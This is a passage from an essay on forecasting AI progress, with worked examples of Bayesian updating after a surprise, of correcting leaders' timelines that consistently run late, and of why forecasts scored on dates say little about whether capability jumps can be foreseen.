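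A large surprise can also be a good reason to change one's mind. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a model that gives some event a 4% chance, and 10% confident in a rival model that gives it a 40% chance. If the event happens, confidence in the rival should rise to 53%. So a revision as big as the AI Futures Project's is not a sign that its members are guessing. But the revision depends on whether the surprising speed-up really happened. If the true speed-up turns out to be near the bottom of METR's range, much of the revision should be undone.

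Forecasters can partly correct errors that consistently run in one direction. If experts repeatedly predict dates that are too late, they can move them earlier, and Todd's finding about company leaders suggests multiplying the leaders' timescales by a number between one and three. Thezvi complains that many of November's revisions only caught up with evidence that had been available for months. But these corrections are too coarse to identify a particular training run. A leader's prediction of one year would become a range of one to three years. If every month in that range were equally likely, a nine-month run inside it would have a 37.5% chance of containing the milestone.

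Even that figure is the chance that AI reaches a milestone during a run, not a measure of how suddenly it gets there. A forecaster could name the wrong year for a milestone even if the model approached it over many months, with each checkpoint slightly better than the last. To learn whether people can foresee jumps, we would need forecasts of how far a checkpoint will depart from the trend of earlier ones, together with the results. The forecasts scored so far are mostly about dates, benchmark results and revenue, so a poor record on them is weak evidence either way about whether people can foresee jumps.
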